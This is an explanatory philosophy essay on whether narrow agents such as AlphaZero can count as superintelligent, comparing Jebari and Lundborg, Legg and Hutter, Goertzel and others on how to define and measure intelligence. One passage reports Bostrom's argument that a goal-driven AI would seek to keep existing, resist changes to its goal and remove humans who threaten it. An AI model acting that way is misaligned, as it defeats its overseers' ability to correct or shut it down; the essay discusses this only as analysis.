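# Can an agent with narrow goals be superintelligent with respect to those goals alone?

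## What the question asks

AlphaZero is a computer program from the AI company DeepMind that plays chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. It plays chess better than any human, but it cannot do anything outside these three games, such as reading a newspaper, holding a conversation or looking for an opponent. A mind that far surpasses human minds is usually called "superintelligent", and whether AlphaZero qualifies depends on what the word means. If it refers to how well an agent achieves its own goals, AlphaZero qualifies, because its only goal is to win. If it refers to ability across the whole range of things that minds do, AlphaZero falls far short, because a ten-year-old child is better at almost everything.

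Chess is a good test case partly because of its history. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo starts by observing that AI systems have met several of the field's "grand challenges", including chess, while remaining very far from the generality people had expected them to need. This could mean that intelligence is made up of separate abilities, or that chess requires less intelligence than people thought.

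### The exchange

In their preprint *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg claim that AlphaZero is superintelligent at its own goal. They deposited it in PhilSci Archive, a repository for the philosophy of science, in December 2019. The journal *AI & Society* published the finished article under the same title, online in October 2020 and in its September 2021 issue.

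Their main thesis is that a machine able to act in only a few kinds of situation cannot turn itself into one able to act in many, however much it improves itself. While arguing for this, they distinguish an agent's intelligence from the range of situations it can act in, and write that an agent with very specialised desires can be superintelligent with regard to those desires without being general. Their example is AlphaZero.

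Soon after the article came out, a critic replied on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The critic agreed that intelligence and agency need separating, but objected to the article's way of doing it because, by the same reasoning, a rock would be superintelligent if it had the goal of behaving like a rock. Part of the complaint is about how the article uses a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 paper *Universal intelligence* sets out a formal measure of machine intelligence. The published article lists that paper in its references, but the preprint does not cite it.

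### Beliefs, desires and agents

Jebari and Lundborg use the belief-desire model to describe agents, and they say it is still the most widely accepted account of action in philosophy. On this model, an action requires both a belief about how the world is and a desire to achieve something in it. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water desires a drink and believes that the kitchen has a tap. They would have no reason to go there without the desire, and wouldn't know where to go without the belief. A popular metaphor compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map helps a traveller arrive, but it doesn't give them a destination, however detailed it is. Philosophers also call this the Humean theory of action, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act.

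Jebari and Lundborg define desiring a state of affairs as being disposed to take whatever actions the agent believes are likely to bring it about. This definition doesn't require the agent to feel anything. Desires differ from beliefs in their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to fit the world, so a person who believes that it is raining can look out of the window and drop the belief on seeing a dry street. A person who *wants* rain and sees a dry street has made no mistake. The world would have to change to match the desire.

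Jebari and Lundborg follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The thing needs no consciousness, brain or nervous system, and they compare their notion to a "minimal agency" that other researchers find even in bacteria. This test is easy to pass, but some of what people say about machines still fails it. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, gives the example of a customer who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate. The remark does not help the customer predict when the chocolate will arrive, so on Dennett's test there is little reason to take it seriously.

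Agents differ in how many kinds of situation they can act in. Jebari and Lundborg describe a thermostat as representing the world through its thermometer and having an instruction to switch on the air conditioning when the reading passes a threshold. That makes it a very specialised agent. A dog is a general agent because it has several senses and its desires can direct its behaviour in many different situations. Generality is a matter of degree, and some machines fall between the thermostat and the dog.

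They loosely define general agency as the ability to act in a diverse set of situations, and they adapt a measure of diversity from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. A set's diversity is the expected difference between a situation picked at random from it and the most similar other situation in the set. One odd consequence is that adding a near copy of a situation already in the set lowers the score, so an agent that learns to cope with one more kitchen counts as slightly less general. The measure does reflect the fact that a large number of situations isn't enough to make a set diverse. A chess program may meet millions of different positions, but nearly every one differs from some other position only in where a single pawn stands.

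An agent's range of action is distinct from the mechanisms that produce it. Cognitive faculties are abilities, such as planning, memory, learning and reasoning, that can serve many goals. The memory that holds a shopping list can also hold a friend's birthday or the opening moves of a chess game. A thermostat's switch serves one purpose and would need a new machine around it to serve another.

### Policies, environments and short programs

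Theorists of artificial intelligence often describe an agent by its *policy*, a rule that gives its next action for every history of what it has observed and done, without mentioning beliefs or desires. A thermostat's policy depends only on the latest reading, while the policy of a person searching for lost keys depends on all the places already searched. A policy specifies what the agent does, but not how it chooses what to do. An enormous table with one entry per history could have the same policy as a mind that thinks through each step.

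The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on. For the thermostat this is a room and the weather outside; for AlphaZero it is a board, the rules and an opponent. In the formal theory, an environment is a rule that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, which are numbers that score how things are going. A chess environment might give no reward until the game is over, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The goal therefore comes from outside the agent, in the rewards, whereas in the belief-desire model it is one of the agent's own desires. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, adds up the reward an agent can expect across all the environments a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones.

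Weighting by simplicity requires a measure of simplicity, and the standard one is program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because it has no pattern that would let a program be much shorter than the record itself. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can compute them, so they count as simple.

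The choice of reference machine makes a bounded difference. If *K* stands for complexity, and U and V are two general-purpose machines, then for every object *x*

K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of a program that makes U imitate V. Since *c* does not depend on *x*, the choice hardly matters for objects of very high complexity. For simple ones it can matter a good deal. Policies and environments are rules, and where a program can carry out the rule, the rule has a complexity in the same sense as a string of digits.

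### Two ways for a goal to be narrow

People sometimes call a goal narrow to mean that it is simple. Bostrom imagines artificial agents whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate digits of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips in all the future they can affect. He thinks an AI with such a goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

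Even a goal this simple can bear on almost every situation. Steel, electricity, money and other people's plans all affect how many paperclips there will be. Bostrom argues more generally that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent has a reason to keep existing so that it can keep working toward the goal. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because a later version of itself that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips. Jebari and Lundborg reach a similar view of the paperclip case. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and came to believe humans would try to stop it, could form a new desire to remove the threat. It would also take up chess if it thought that defeating AlphaZero would further its aims.

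The word "narrow" can also mean that a goal bears on few situations. Jebari and Lundborg describe AlphaZero's goal at chess as organising the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position according to the rules. They distinguish this from a desire to win chess matches. An agent with that desire, and adequate beliefs about the world, would try to persuade people to play against it, whereas AlphaZero's goal only gives it a reason to choose one move over another. They call the desire to win matches more "productive", meaning that it can direct behaviour in a more diverse set of situations.

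Narrowness of content and narrowness of reach do not go together. The rules of chess take several pages to write out, against one line for the paperclip goal, and yet the paperclip goal reaches much further. (Program length might reverse the order of content, since a program that recognises checkmate is short and one that recognises a paperclip in any light and from any angle is probably not. The difference in reach stays the same either way.)

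The question about superintelligence is clear only when the agent's goal has limited reach. AlphaZero's goal is limited to winning board games, so we have to choose between calling it superintelligent at those games and calling it superintelligent outright. An agent that made paperclips better than any human could, by whatever means the world allows, would have to predict markets, plan supply chains and anticipate the people who wanted the steel for something else. It may well need every general faculty there is, in which case we wouldn't have to choose between the two descriptions.

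### The definitions and the points in dispute

Jebari and Lundborg call an agent superintelligent with respect to a goal if it is better than any human at achieving that goal, whatever else it can or cannot do. The critic uses Bostrom's definition from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a superintelligence far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. A weaker term, *superhuman at a task*, is neutral between these definitions. It means that an agent performs the task better than the best humans, and implies nothing about the agent's intelligence. Neither side denies that AlphaZero is superhuman at chess.

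They disagree on three points. The first is whether a goal that takes no ability to achieve, like the rock's imaginary goal of behaving like a rock, refutes the goal-relative definition or only marks its limit. The second is whether doing better than humans is enough to count as superintelligent, or whether it also matters why the humans do worse. The third, which concerns AlphaZero more than the wording of a definition, is which mental faculties an agent needs to play a single game better than anyone alive, and whether those faculties could serve any other goal.

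## The case for intelligence relative to an agent's own desires

In the preprint of *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg spend little more than a page on the claim that AlphaZero is superintelligent at its own goal. In steps, the argument is:

1. An agent's intelligence is its ability to change the world in accordance with its desires.
2. Desires can be very specialised. When AlphaZero plays chess, its only desire is to get the pieces into a winning position under the rules.
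3. A machine with a specific instruction is superintelligent with regard to that instruction if it is better than any human at making the world fit it.
4. AlphaZero is better than any human at getting chess pieces into a winning position.
5. So AlphaZero is superintelligent with regard to its desire.
6. AlphaZero can act in very few kinds of situation, so it is not a general agent.
7. So an agent can be superintelligent with regard to its desires without being general.

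Nobody in the exchange disputes steps 4 and 6. Step 3 uses human performance as the standard, which is open to challenge, but the argument depends mostly on step 1. That step refers only to the agent's own desires, so being bad at everything else doesn't count against an agent that wants only one thing.

The preprint and the published article word the claim differently, but the meaning is the same. In the preprint, an agent with very specialised desires "can be superintelligent with regards to those desires without being general". In the article's version, which the critic quotes as "Claim 1", the agent has "very specialized goals or desires" and the sentence ends "without being a general agent". The bigger change is to step 1. In the article, as the critic quotes it, the definition of intelligence comes from Legg and Hutter (misquoted, the critic says) and requires success in a wide range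 of environments. The preprint's own definition suits the argument better, since AlphaZero can't succeed in a wide range of environments.

The abstract of the published article also calls AlphaZero "superintelligent" without specifying at what. Under step 1, this omission doesn't matter for an agent with a single desire. But a person has thousands of desires and is good at satisfying some and very bad at satisfying others, so step 1 doesn't give a person a single level of intelligence without a rule for combining how well they satisfy each desire.

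Jebari and Lundborg add that cats are very general but not superintelligent. If they are right about both cats and AlphaZero, generality and superintelligence can each occur without the other. Cats are not superintelligent on Bostrom's definition either, so only the AlphaZero example requires defining superintelligence relative to an agent's own desires.

### Failing at goals the machine doesn't have

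Jebari and Lundborg think the claim about AlphaZero sounds wrong because we usually apply the word "intelligent" to people, who are very general agents. They imagine an experimenter telling someone to collect apples from a tree. The person can't reach the apples and doesn't realise that a nearby ladder would help. We would call this unintelligent, because the instruction left open how to get the apples.

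Suppose a fruit-picking machine is instructed to raise its arm to full height and close its gripper on anything round. It also ignores the ladder, but the ladder is irrelevant to its instruction, so it hasn't overlooked a way to get anything it wants. An observer who assumes the machine wants apples will think it is as stupid as the person.

Jebari and Lundborg say we make this mistake with household machines. On their account, a thermostat desires only to act on its thermometer's reading. It seems stupid for not closing the blinds against the sun if we assume it wants the room to be comfortable. If direct sunlight heats the thermometer, the thermostat will cool a room that is already too cold, and it will have done exactly what it desired. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck also looks stupid if we assume it is trying to clean the room, which Jebari and Lundborg deny. They say a Roomba's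 desires are more like "turn at a random angle after bumping into something", and they credit the roboticist Rodney Brooks with seeing how much useful behaviour such simple rules can produce.

This may make success too easy. If we read a machine's desires off its instructions, every machine that isn't broken counts as getting everything it wants. The critic similarly objects that saying a vacuum cleaner has the goal of following its instructions adds nothing to saying that it follows them. The critic prefers what Dennett calls the design stance, predicting what a thing will do from what its makers designed it to do. The critic also considers this mainly a dispute about words.

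AlphaZero is a better candidate for having a desire than the Roomba. Someone who knows that AlphaZero wants to win can predict that it will beat them without being able to predict any of its moves, so attributing the desire passes Dennett's test. But being told that a Roomba "wants" to turn after a bump only lets someone predict that it will do so. The argument about AlphaZero could therefore hold even if thermostats and vacuum cleaners have no desires.

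### Productive desires

For Jebari and Lundborg, an agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive. A productive desire typically directs behaviour in many situations by combining with beliefs to produce new, more specific desires. In their example, a rabbit that desires to satisfy its hunger comes to believe there is tasty salad nearby, and so desires to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to win also produces further desires, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but they are all about the board.

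A desire can be unproductive because it applies only within a limited domain, as AlphaZero's does, or because it is too specific to produce any other desire, as a thermostat's is. The thermostat's desire is about a real room, but the thermostat can do only one thing about it.

Their comparison with pain shows that a desire can sound specific and still lead an agent to learn many things. A program penalized for losing at chess is penalized for nothing else, so it would need a new loss function (the formula that scores its errors) to learn Tetris. An animal hurt by one thing also learns to avoid many similar things. "Avoid pain" is therefore a short but very general instruction.

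A commenter on the critic's post gave another example, of two robots that twitch. One twitches because its code makes it twitch. The other tries to twitch as many times as possible before something destroys it, so only the second robot has any reason to protect itself.

From the outside, it can be hard to tell which sort of desire a machine has. Jebari and Lundborg discuss a game from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which a computer steers a character through a maze and earns a reward when the character saves sheep. A wolf can kill the character, and Tegmark says the computer acquires a desire to preserve its life. Jebari and Lundborg say the computer has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves gets the highest score, and that it wouldn't avoid a different predator in the maze. They report no test of this prediction. A system that had learned to recognise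 threats in general would avoid the new predator, so the result probably depends on the system and its training.

### Can a specialised agent become general?

Jebari and Lundborg use productive desires to argue that AlphaZero cannot make itself general. An agent can correct its beliefs by observing the world, but they hold that a new desire can only come from desires the agent already has, and can't be more productive than the one it came from. AlphaZero's desire to win can produce a desire to move a pawn, but not the reverse. So AlphaZero could keep improving at chess without ever wanting anything else.

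This is Jebari and Lundborg's case against *spontaneous emergence*, in which a specialised agent becomes general as a by-product of its own improvement. In *accidental emergence*, researchers build a general agent while believing it to be specialised. Jebari and Lundborg consider this unlikely but don't argue the point at length. Their example of it is Iron Ore AI, a machine of low intelligence with a productive desire to make pig iron, which becomes intelligent enough to learn that there is ore under people's homes.

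The critic replies that desires can also arise when something modifies the agent. Training an AI to play the strategy game StarCraft takes a system with no desires and adjusts its parameters until it wants to win. If desires could only come from earlier desires, no agent could acquire its first one.

Jebari and Lundborg can stop the regress, because they allow an external influence, such as a programmer or natural selection, to supply a desire. But it isn't clear what counts as external. An AI in training consists of a policy and an optimiser, the procedure that updates the policy. If the agent is only the policy, its desires come from outside. If the agent includes the optimiser, it can start without general agency and develop it from within, given a complex enough training environment. The critic concludes that the distinction between spontaneous and accidental emergence depends only on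 where we draw the agent's boundary. Jebari and Lundborg might answer that a policy with an optimiser is already a general agent. In that case the evolutionary search in Bostrom's example is also a general agent, so Bostrom never claimed that a specialised agent could become general.

The critic seems right about the boundary. A narrower claim still holds, that an agent can't reason its way from a desire about chess to a desire about something else. This dispute doesn't affect the case for relative superintelligence, because AlphaZero's skill at chess doesn't depend on what it might become.

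Asking where goals come from also leads to a different criticism of step 1. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to definitions of intelligence that take an agent's goals as given. Defining a goal defines a problem, and they think general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problems to solve. AlphaZero doesn't do this, because its makers chose the problem. Under step 1, choosing a good problem counts as intelligent only if it serves some desire the agent already has. The criticism seems weaker for people than for AlphaZero, since a scientist who picks a fruitful question presumably does so out of a wider desire to understand something.

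Weinbaum and Veitas also offer some support for the relative view. They argue that a "universal goal" would be absurd, because any course of action that serves some goals works against others. On their view, an agent can act intelligently only from the perspective of a particular goal.

### Accounts that tie intelligence to tasks

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reach a similar position without relying on desires. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. In one of their examples, three men have Alzheimer's disease. The first walks from his hotel to a museum in Manhattan by turning at random, and eventually arrives because the street grid limits where he can go. The second has a notebook with directions and is much quicker. The third has lost his phone on a hike in the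 woods and can't find his car. If the third man had the ability to navigate on his own, it would be hard to explain why he fails. Barack and Jaegle therefore attribute the ability to the man plus the street grid, or the man plus the notebook.

They raise the objection that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. They answer by counting only the surroundings that matter for a particular type of task. This includes the notebook but excludes air, which people need for everything. They admit that this won't settle every case. Someone who denies that a notebook can be part of what is intelligent can still accept that an agent that succeeds at a task in one setting may fail at it in another.

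Barack and Jaegle conclude that we can define intelligence only with respect to some set of tasks, and they apply this to tests of general intelligence too. Suppose one agent scores 1.0 on a first test and 0 on a second, while another scores 0.5 on both. The agents rank equally if the tests have equal weight, but any other weighting ranks one above the other. Averaging scores over a large collection of tests has the same problem. In their view, this defines another specific task, doing well on that collection, and they say the same of Legg and Hutter's measure.

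This helps Jebari and Lundborg, but it also limits the comparisons they can make. Barack and Jaegle say that no single scale of intelligence applies to all agents in all contexts, which means a ranking of AlphaZero against a cat would make no sense. They do allow comparisons on a fixed task with a fixed measure, so AlphaZero can be better than any human at chess.

Their view also makes it harder to know how much credit an agent deserves for a success. They describe Fred, who mastered stone toolmaking after years of apprenticeship, and George, who lives in the year 3000 and makes far better tools by pushing buttons on a machine. Much of George's advantage over Fred comes from the machine.

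Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place views like these on a spectrum from realism, which holds that intelligence is a single capacity measurable across all systems, to pluralism, which holds that there are many capacities, each tied to its context. Pluralists cite, for example, the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well in featureless terrain but would fail badly in a forest. Oldenburg and colleagues list claims of the form "more intelligent at task T" as an intermediate position, which puts Jebari and Lundborg's view somewhere in the middle.

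Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a drawback of pluralism. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Jebari and Lundborg partly avoid this problem because they require an agent to outperform every human, although a thermostat might meet even that requirement by regulating temperature without a break.

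### Goertzel's measure

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has worked out a mathematical version of relative intelligence. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, starts from Legg and Hutter's measure but replaces its fixed weighting of environments with whatever distributions over goals and environments the assessor chooses. His later survey, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), gives the formula in full. For an agent with policy π, it is

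Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(*g*, μ) · τ(*g*, μ, *T*) · V(π, μ, *g*, *T*),

where the sum is over environments μ, goals *g* and periods of time *T*. V is how well the agent can expect to achieve the goal in that environment over that period. The weight of the environment is ν, and γ is the weight of the goal within it. The factor τ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 if it isn't, so that nobody marks a chess player down for not having won after two moves.

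The ranking of two agents can depend entirely on the weights given to different goals. In an invented example, AlphaZero scores 1 at winning chess and 0 at cooking dinner, while a person scores 0.2 and 0.9. If chess has weight *w* and dinner has weight 1 − *w*, AlphaZero's total is *w* and the person's is 0.9 − 0.7*w*, so AlphaZero ranks higher when *w* is above about 0.53. When all the weight is on chess, the measure is expected success at chess, which is close to what Jebari and Lundborg mean by intelligence with regard to one desire.

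Goertzel measures generality separately. For each combination of environment, goal and period, he takes the agent's success per unit of computing resources, applies the weights, and divides by the total to get a set of shares *p* that add up to 1. The agent's *intellectual breadth* is the entropy of these shares,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

which is higher when the shares are more evenly spread. If AlphaZero's success came equally from its three games and nowhere else, its breadth would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An agent that did equally well in a thousand contexts would have a breadth of about 10 bits. It would have the same 10 bits if it did equally *badly* in all of them (as long as it had some success), because the division removes any information about how good the agent is. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel says that breadth is largely independent of how capable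 the agent is. This is a formal counterpart of Jebari and Lundborg's claim about cats and AlphaZero.

Goertzel wouldn't necessarily agree that AlphaZero is superintelligent. He describes his formula as a measure of *general* intelligence that captures the achievement of complex goals in complex environments. The formula allows all the weight to go on one goal, but he designed it for humans and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with some specialisation. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes real general intelligences as inevitably biased towards certain goals and environments, because resources are limited. On this view, every real agent is specialised to some extent, and AlphaZero is an extreme case.

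The accounts also differ over whose goals count. The goals in Goertzel's formula and the tasks in Barack and Jaegle's account can come from an assessor, who could give AlphaZero the task of cooking dinner and lower its score for failing. Jebari and Lundborg count only the agent's own desires. This has some precedent among the definitions that Legg and Hutter compiled in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). One requires behaviour that suits "the ends of the system", and another requires behaviour that suits an agent's circumstances and its goal. But AlphaZero would struggle to meet the other conditions in these definitions, since the first also requires the system to adapt to the demands of its environment and the second requires flexibility when goals change.

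### What the relative notion is good for

In people, success at one hard thing is often a sign of other abilities. Someone who wins a chess tournament has also found the venue, read the rules and probably talked with an opponent. The same inference fails for AlphaZero, which has none of these other abilities. Defining intelligence relative to an agent's own desires avoids this mistake, because calling AlphaZero superintelligent *at chess* leaves open whether it can do anything else. It also avoids the opposite mistake of concluding that a machine does its job badly because it ignores a problem that was never part of the job.

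People have made the first mistake about AI before. Oldenburg and colleagues discuss the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticism of treating each narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence. She cites the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Calling the agent "superhuman at chess" would avoid both mistakes just as well. To justify "superintelligent" instead, Jebari and Lundborg need step 1 to be right about what intelligence is, and Legg and Hutter define it differently, as the ability to achieve goals in general.

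## The case that superintelligence must be general

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." According to the critic, Jebari and Lundborg's article changed this to the ability to achieve *its* goals, and the added word misled them.

AlphaZero's inability to do a crossword counts against it if the goals can be any that someone might set, but not if the word "its" limits them to the agent's own. Even the misquoted version, which includes "its", requires a wide range of environments, and a chess program could meet that condition only if every new opponent counted as a new environment.

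Legg and Hutter arrived at their sentence by comparing ten definitions from psychology and keeping what they had in common. One of them, Robert Sternberg's, is close to Jebari and Lundborg's view. He calls intelligence a person's skill in achieving whatever they want from life, which might be good grades for one person and a basketball career for another. But Legg and Hutter take the shared feature to be the capacity to succeed "with respect to various goals". They also cite a statement signed by 52 experts, which describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability". And most of the ten definitions stress learning and adapting, which would be pointless for an agent that knew its situation fully in advance. The critic therefore seems right about what Legg and Hutter meant.

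### One goal, many environments

The agent in Legg and Hutter's formal theory has only one goal, which complicates the argument. They considered building a goal into each agent, which is roughly AlphaZero's situation, but rejected this because it would limit each agent to that goal. They also rejected telling the agent its goal in words, because that would rule out agents without language. Instead, the environment sends a reward with each observation, and the agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible.

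One environment rewards an agent for winning a game and another for solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. In a narrow sense the animal's goal is always to get treats, but in a broader sense its goal changes with the trick the trainer wants it to do.

So it would be accurate to speak of their agent's goal in the narrow sense. The generality comes from the range of environments, since the agent has to learn what earns reward in each one. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. A program that can only play chess can't do this, although the game is far simpler than chess.

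### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a number, the agent's universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π).

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(μ, π) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit. The sum lies between 0 and 1.

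The weights are needed because an infinite number of environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should continue it with 10, even though a more complicated rule, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for guessing the simpler rule.

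No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests for later.

They also describe "a super intelligent agent", meaning the agent with the highest possible score. This is AIXI, a theoretical agent from Hutter's earlier work that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, weighted by simplicity and by what it has seen so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. The scale measures breadth, so if superintelligence means scoring near the top of it, a chess specialist cannot be superintelligent.

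### Deep Blue against a table

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They rank it below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. When an observation recurs, the program takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise.

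This program can't learn to alternate between two buttons for a reward, because it ignores its own previous action. In another example, it mostly sits at the bottom of a playground slide collecting a small reward, though climbing up would earn a larger one a moment later. But it will learn some pattern in a great many environments, while Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns outside chess.

To illustrate the effect on the score with invented numbers, suppose there are only four environments. Three are simple, with a complexity of 5 bits each, and the fourth is chess, at 200 bits. Deep Blue earns 0.1 in each simple environment and 1 in chess, while the learner earns 0.5 and 0.

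| | Weight of each | Deep Blue's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple environments | 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031 | 0.1 each | 0.5 each |
| Chess | 2^(−200) ≈ 6 × 10^(−61) | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.009 | about 0.047 |

The learner scores five times as high. Deep Blue's perfect result in chess adds a negligible amount to its total, about 6 × 10^(−61). Even if chess were as simple as the other three, Deep Blue would still score lower than the learner, because its total would only rise to about 0.041.

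By the same arithmetic, AlphaZero's superhuman skill adds almost nothing to its score on this measure. In this example, the scores of a beginner and the best player in the world differ by at most 6 × 10^(−61). Complex environments matter collectively because there are so many of them, but each one has almost no effect on the score. Someone who thinks superhuman chess must show at least *some* unusual intelligence will find this hard to accept.

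Legg and Hutter make another point about Deep Blue that doesn't depend on the weights. If the rules of chess changed, they say, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. They call this flexibility one of the most important differences between humans and many AI systems of their time.

### Why one environment is too few

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that no single environment can measure intelligence, at least when neither the agent nor the environment involves chance. For any agent, there is another that earns exactly the same reward in that environment while ignoring everything it observes. Suppose a chess opponent always answers the same moves in the same way. If AlphaZero beats it once, a program that replays AlphaZero's moves without looking at the board will beat that opponent every time.

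This is less damaging to Jebari and Lundborg's position than it may look. AlphaZero beats opponents it has never played, which a fixed list of moves wouldn't do. Chess skill, as ordinarily understood, already means doing well in many environments, though they are all very similar.

Alexander proposes to compare two agents by holding an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. Judging agents by one environment alone makes that environment a dictator. If there are only finitely many environments, a theorem about elections by the economist Kenneth Arrow makes a dictator hard to avoid. With infinitely many, mathematicians can prove that fair ways to count the votes exist, but can't write one down. So Alexander's argument supports judging intelligence across many environments, but doesn't provide a usable way to do it.

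### Who decides what is simple?

Universal intelligence depends on the reference machine used to measure program length. Changing the machine changes complexities by a bounded number of bits, but the formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

In the invented example, suppose the reference machine has a built-in instruction for chess, so that chess takes 2 bits instead of 200. Chess then has a weight of 0.25. Deep Blue scores about 0.26 and the learner still scores about 0.047, so Deep Blue now ranks above the learner. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

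Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of any policy a computer can carry out, such as "do nothing", arbitrarily close to the top score.

Their proof uses an environment that behaves just like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. Leike and Hutter then choose a machine that gives this environment far more weight than everything else together, for example 100 to 1. An agent that acts can expect a reward of at most about 0.01, because it gets something only in the unlikely case that it isn't in this environment. Doing nothing is better as long as it would ordinarily earn more than that. The agent can't find out which case it is in without taking the risk, since the two look identical until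 it acts. Leike and Hutter call this weighting a "dogmatic prior".

The construction makes doing nothing close to the best available policy by lowering what every other policy can earn, not by raising the reward for doing nothing.

They can also choose weights that make AIXI score close to 0, when the top score is close to 1. They work out which action AIXI takes first, then put nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward after that action and the maximum reward after any other.

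Leike and Hutter say we should consider machines like the dogmatic one unnatural. Such a machine has a very short program for a complicated and unusual environment, which a sensible standard of simplicity presumably wouldn't allow. But nobody has managed to define "natural" here. One suggestion is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but Leike and Hutter point out that choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. They also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, which failed because no stable ranking of the kind he wanted exists.

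These results undermine the idea that the formula measures generality from no particular point of view, since someone still has to choose which environments matter most. Barack and Jaegle had argued that a test of general intelligence is one more specific task, and the proofs are a mathematical counterpart to their argument. The results don't show that Deep Blue is as intelligent as a flexible learner. A machine with chess built in seems like a strange standard for measuring simplicity, and Legg and Hutter report that natural choices of machine made little difference to their ranking of simple agents.

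### Are humans general?

Humans may not be very general, which is awkward for the claim that superintelligence requires generality. Legg and Hutter themselves note that much of the human brain handles information from human senses, which makes it "quite specialised". They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, but say it is difficult to know without experiments.

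Suppose a chess program's screen shuffles its pixels according to a fixed rule, so that every position produces its own pattern of coloured dots. The rule can be short, and no information is lost. A person could no longer see the board, but the table-keeping learner would do exactly as well as before, because it treats each picture as an arbitrary symbol.

Evolution offers a reason to expect this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its evolved intelligence can't be separated from its values. If so, human needs shaped human intelligence, and it would be surprising if that intelligence worked equally well for everything else.

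Some critics go further and argue that no agent can be general. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which, roughly, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem gets equal weight. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight. This answers the objection, but that weighting depends on the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter showed.

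A better reply is that general intelligence doesn't have to be universal. A person who can't read the shuffled screen could notice that the dots follow a rule and write a program to unshuffle them. People also learn games, jobs and languages that played no part in their evolution. AlphaZero can do none of this. Humans may be specialised compared with AIXI and still be far more general than a chess program, and the case against calling AlphaZero superintelligent depends only on their being more general than it is.

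### Bostrom's definition and "savants"

Bostrom's definition avoids most of these problems because it requires only that an agent far exceed humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Nobody has to weigh every possible environment, and the shuffled screen doesn't matter unless somebody is interested in it. The word "virtually" also allows for a few gaps.

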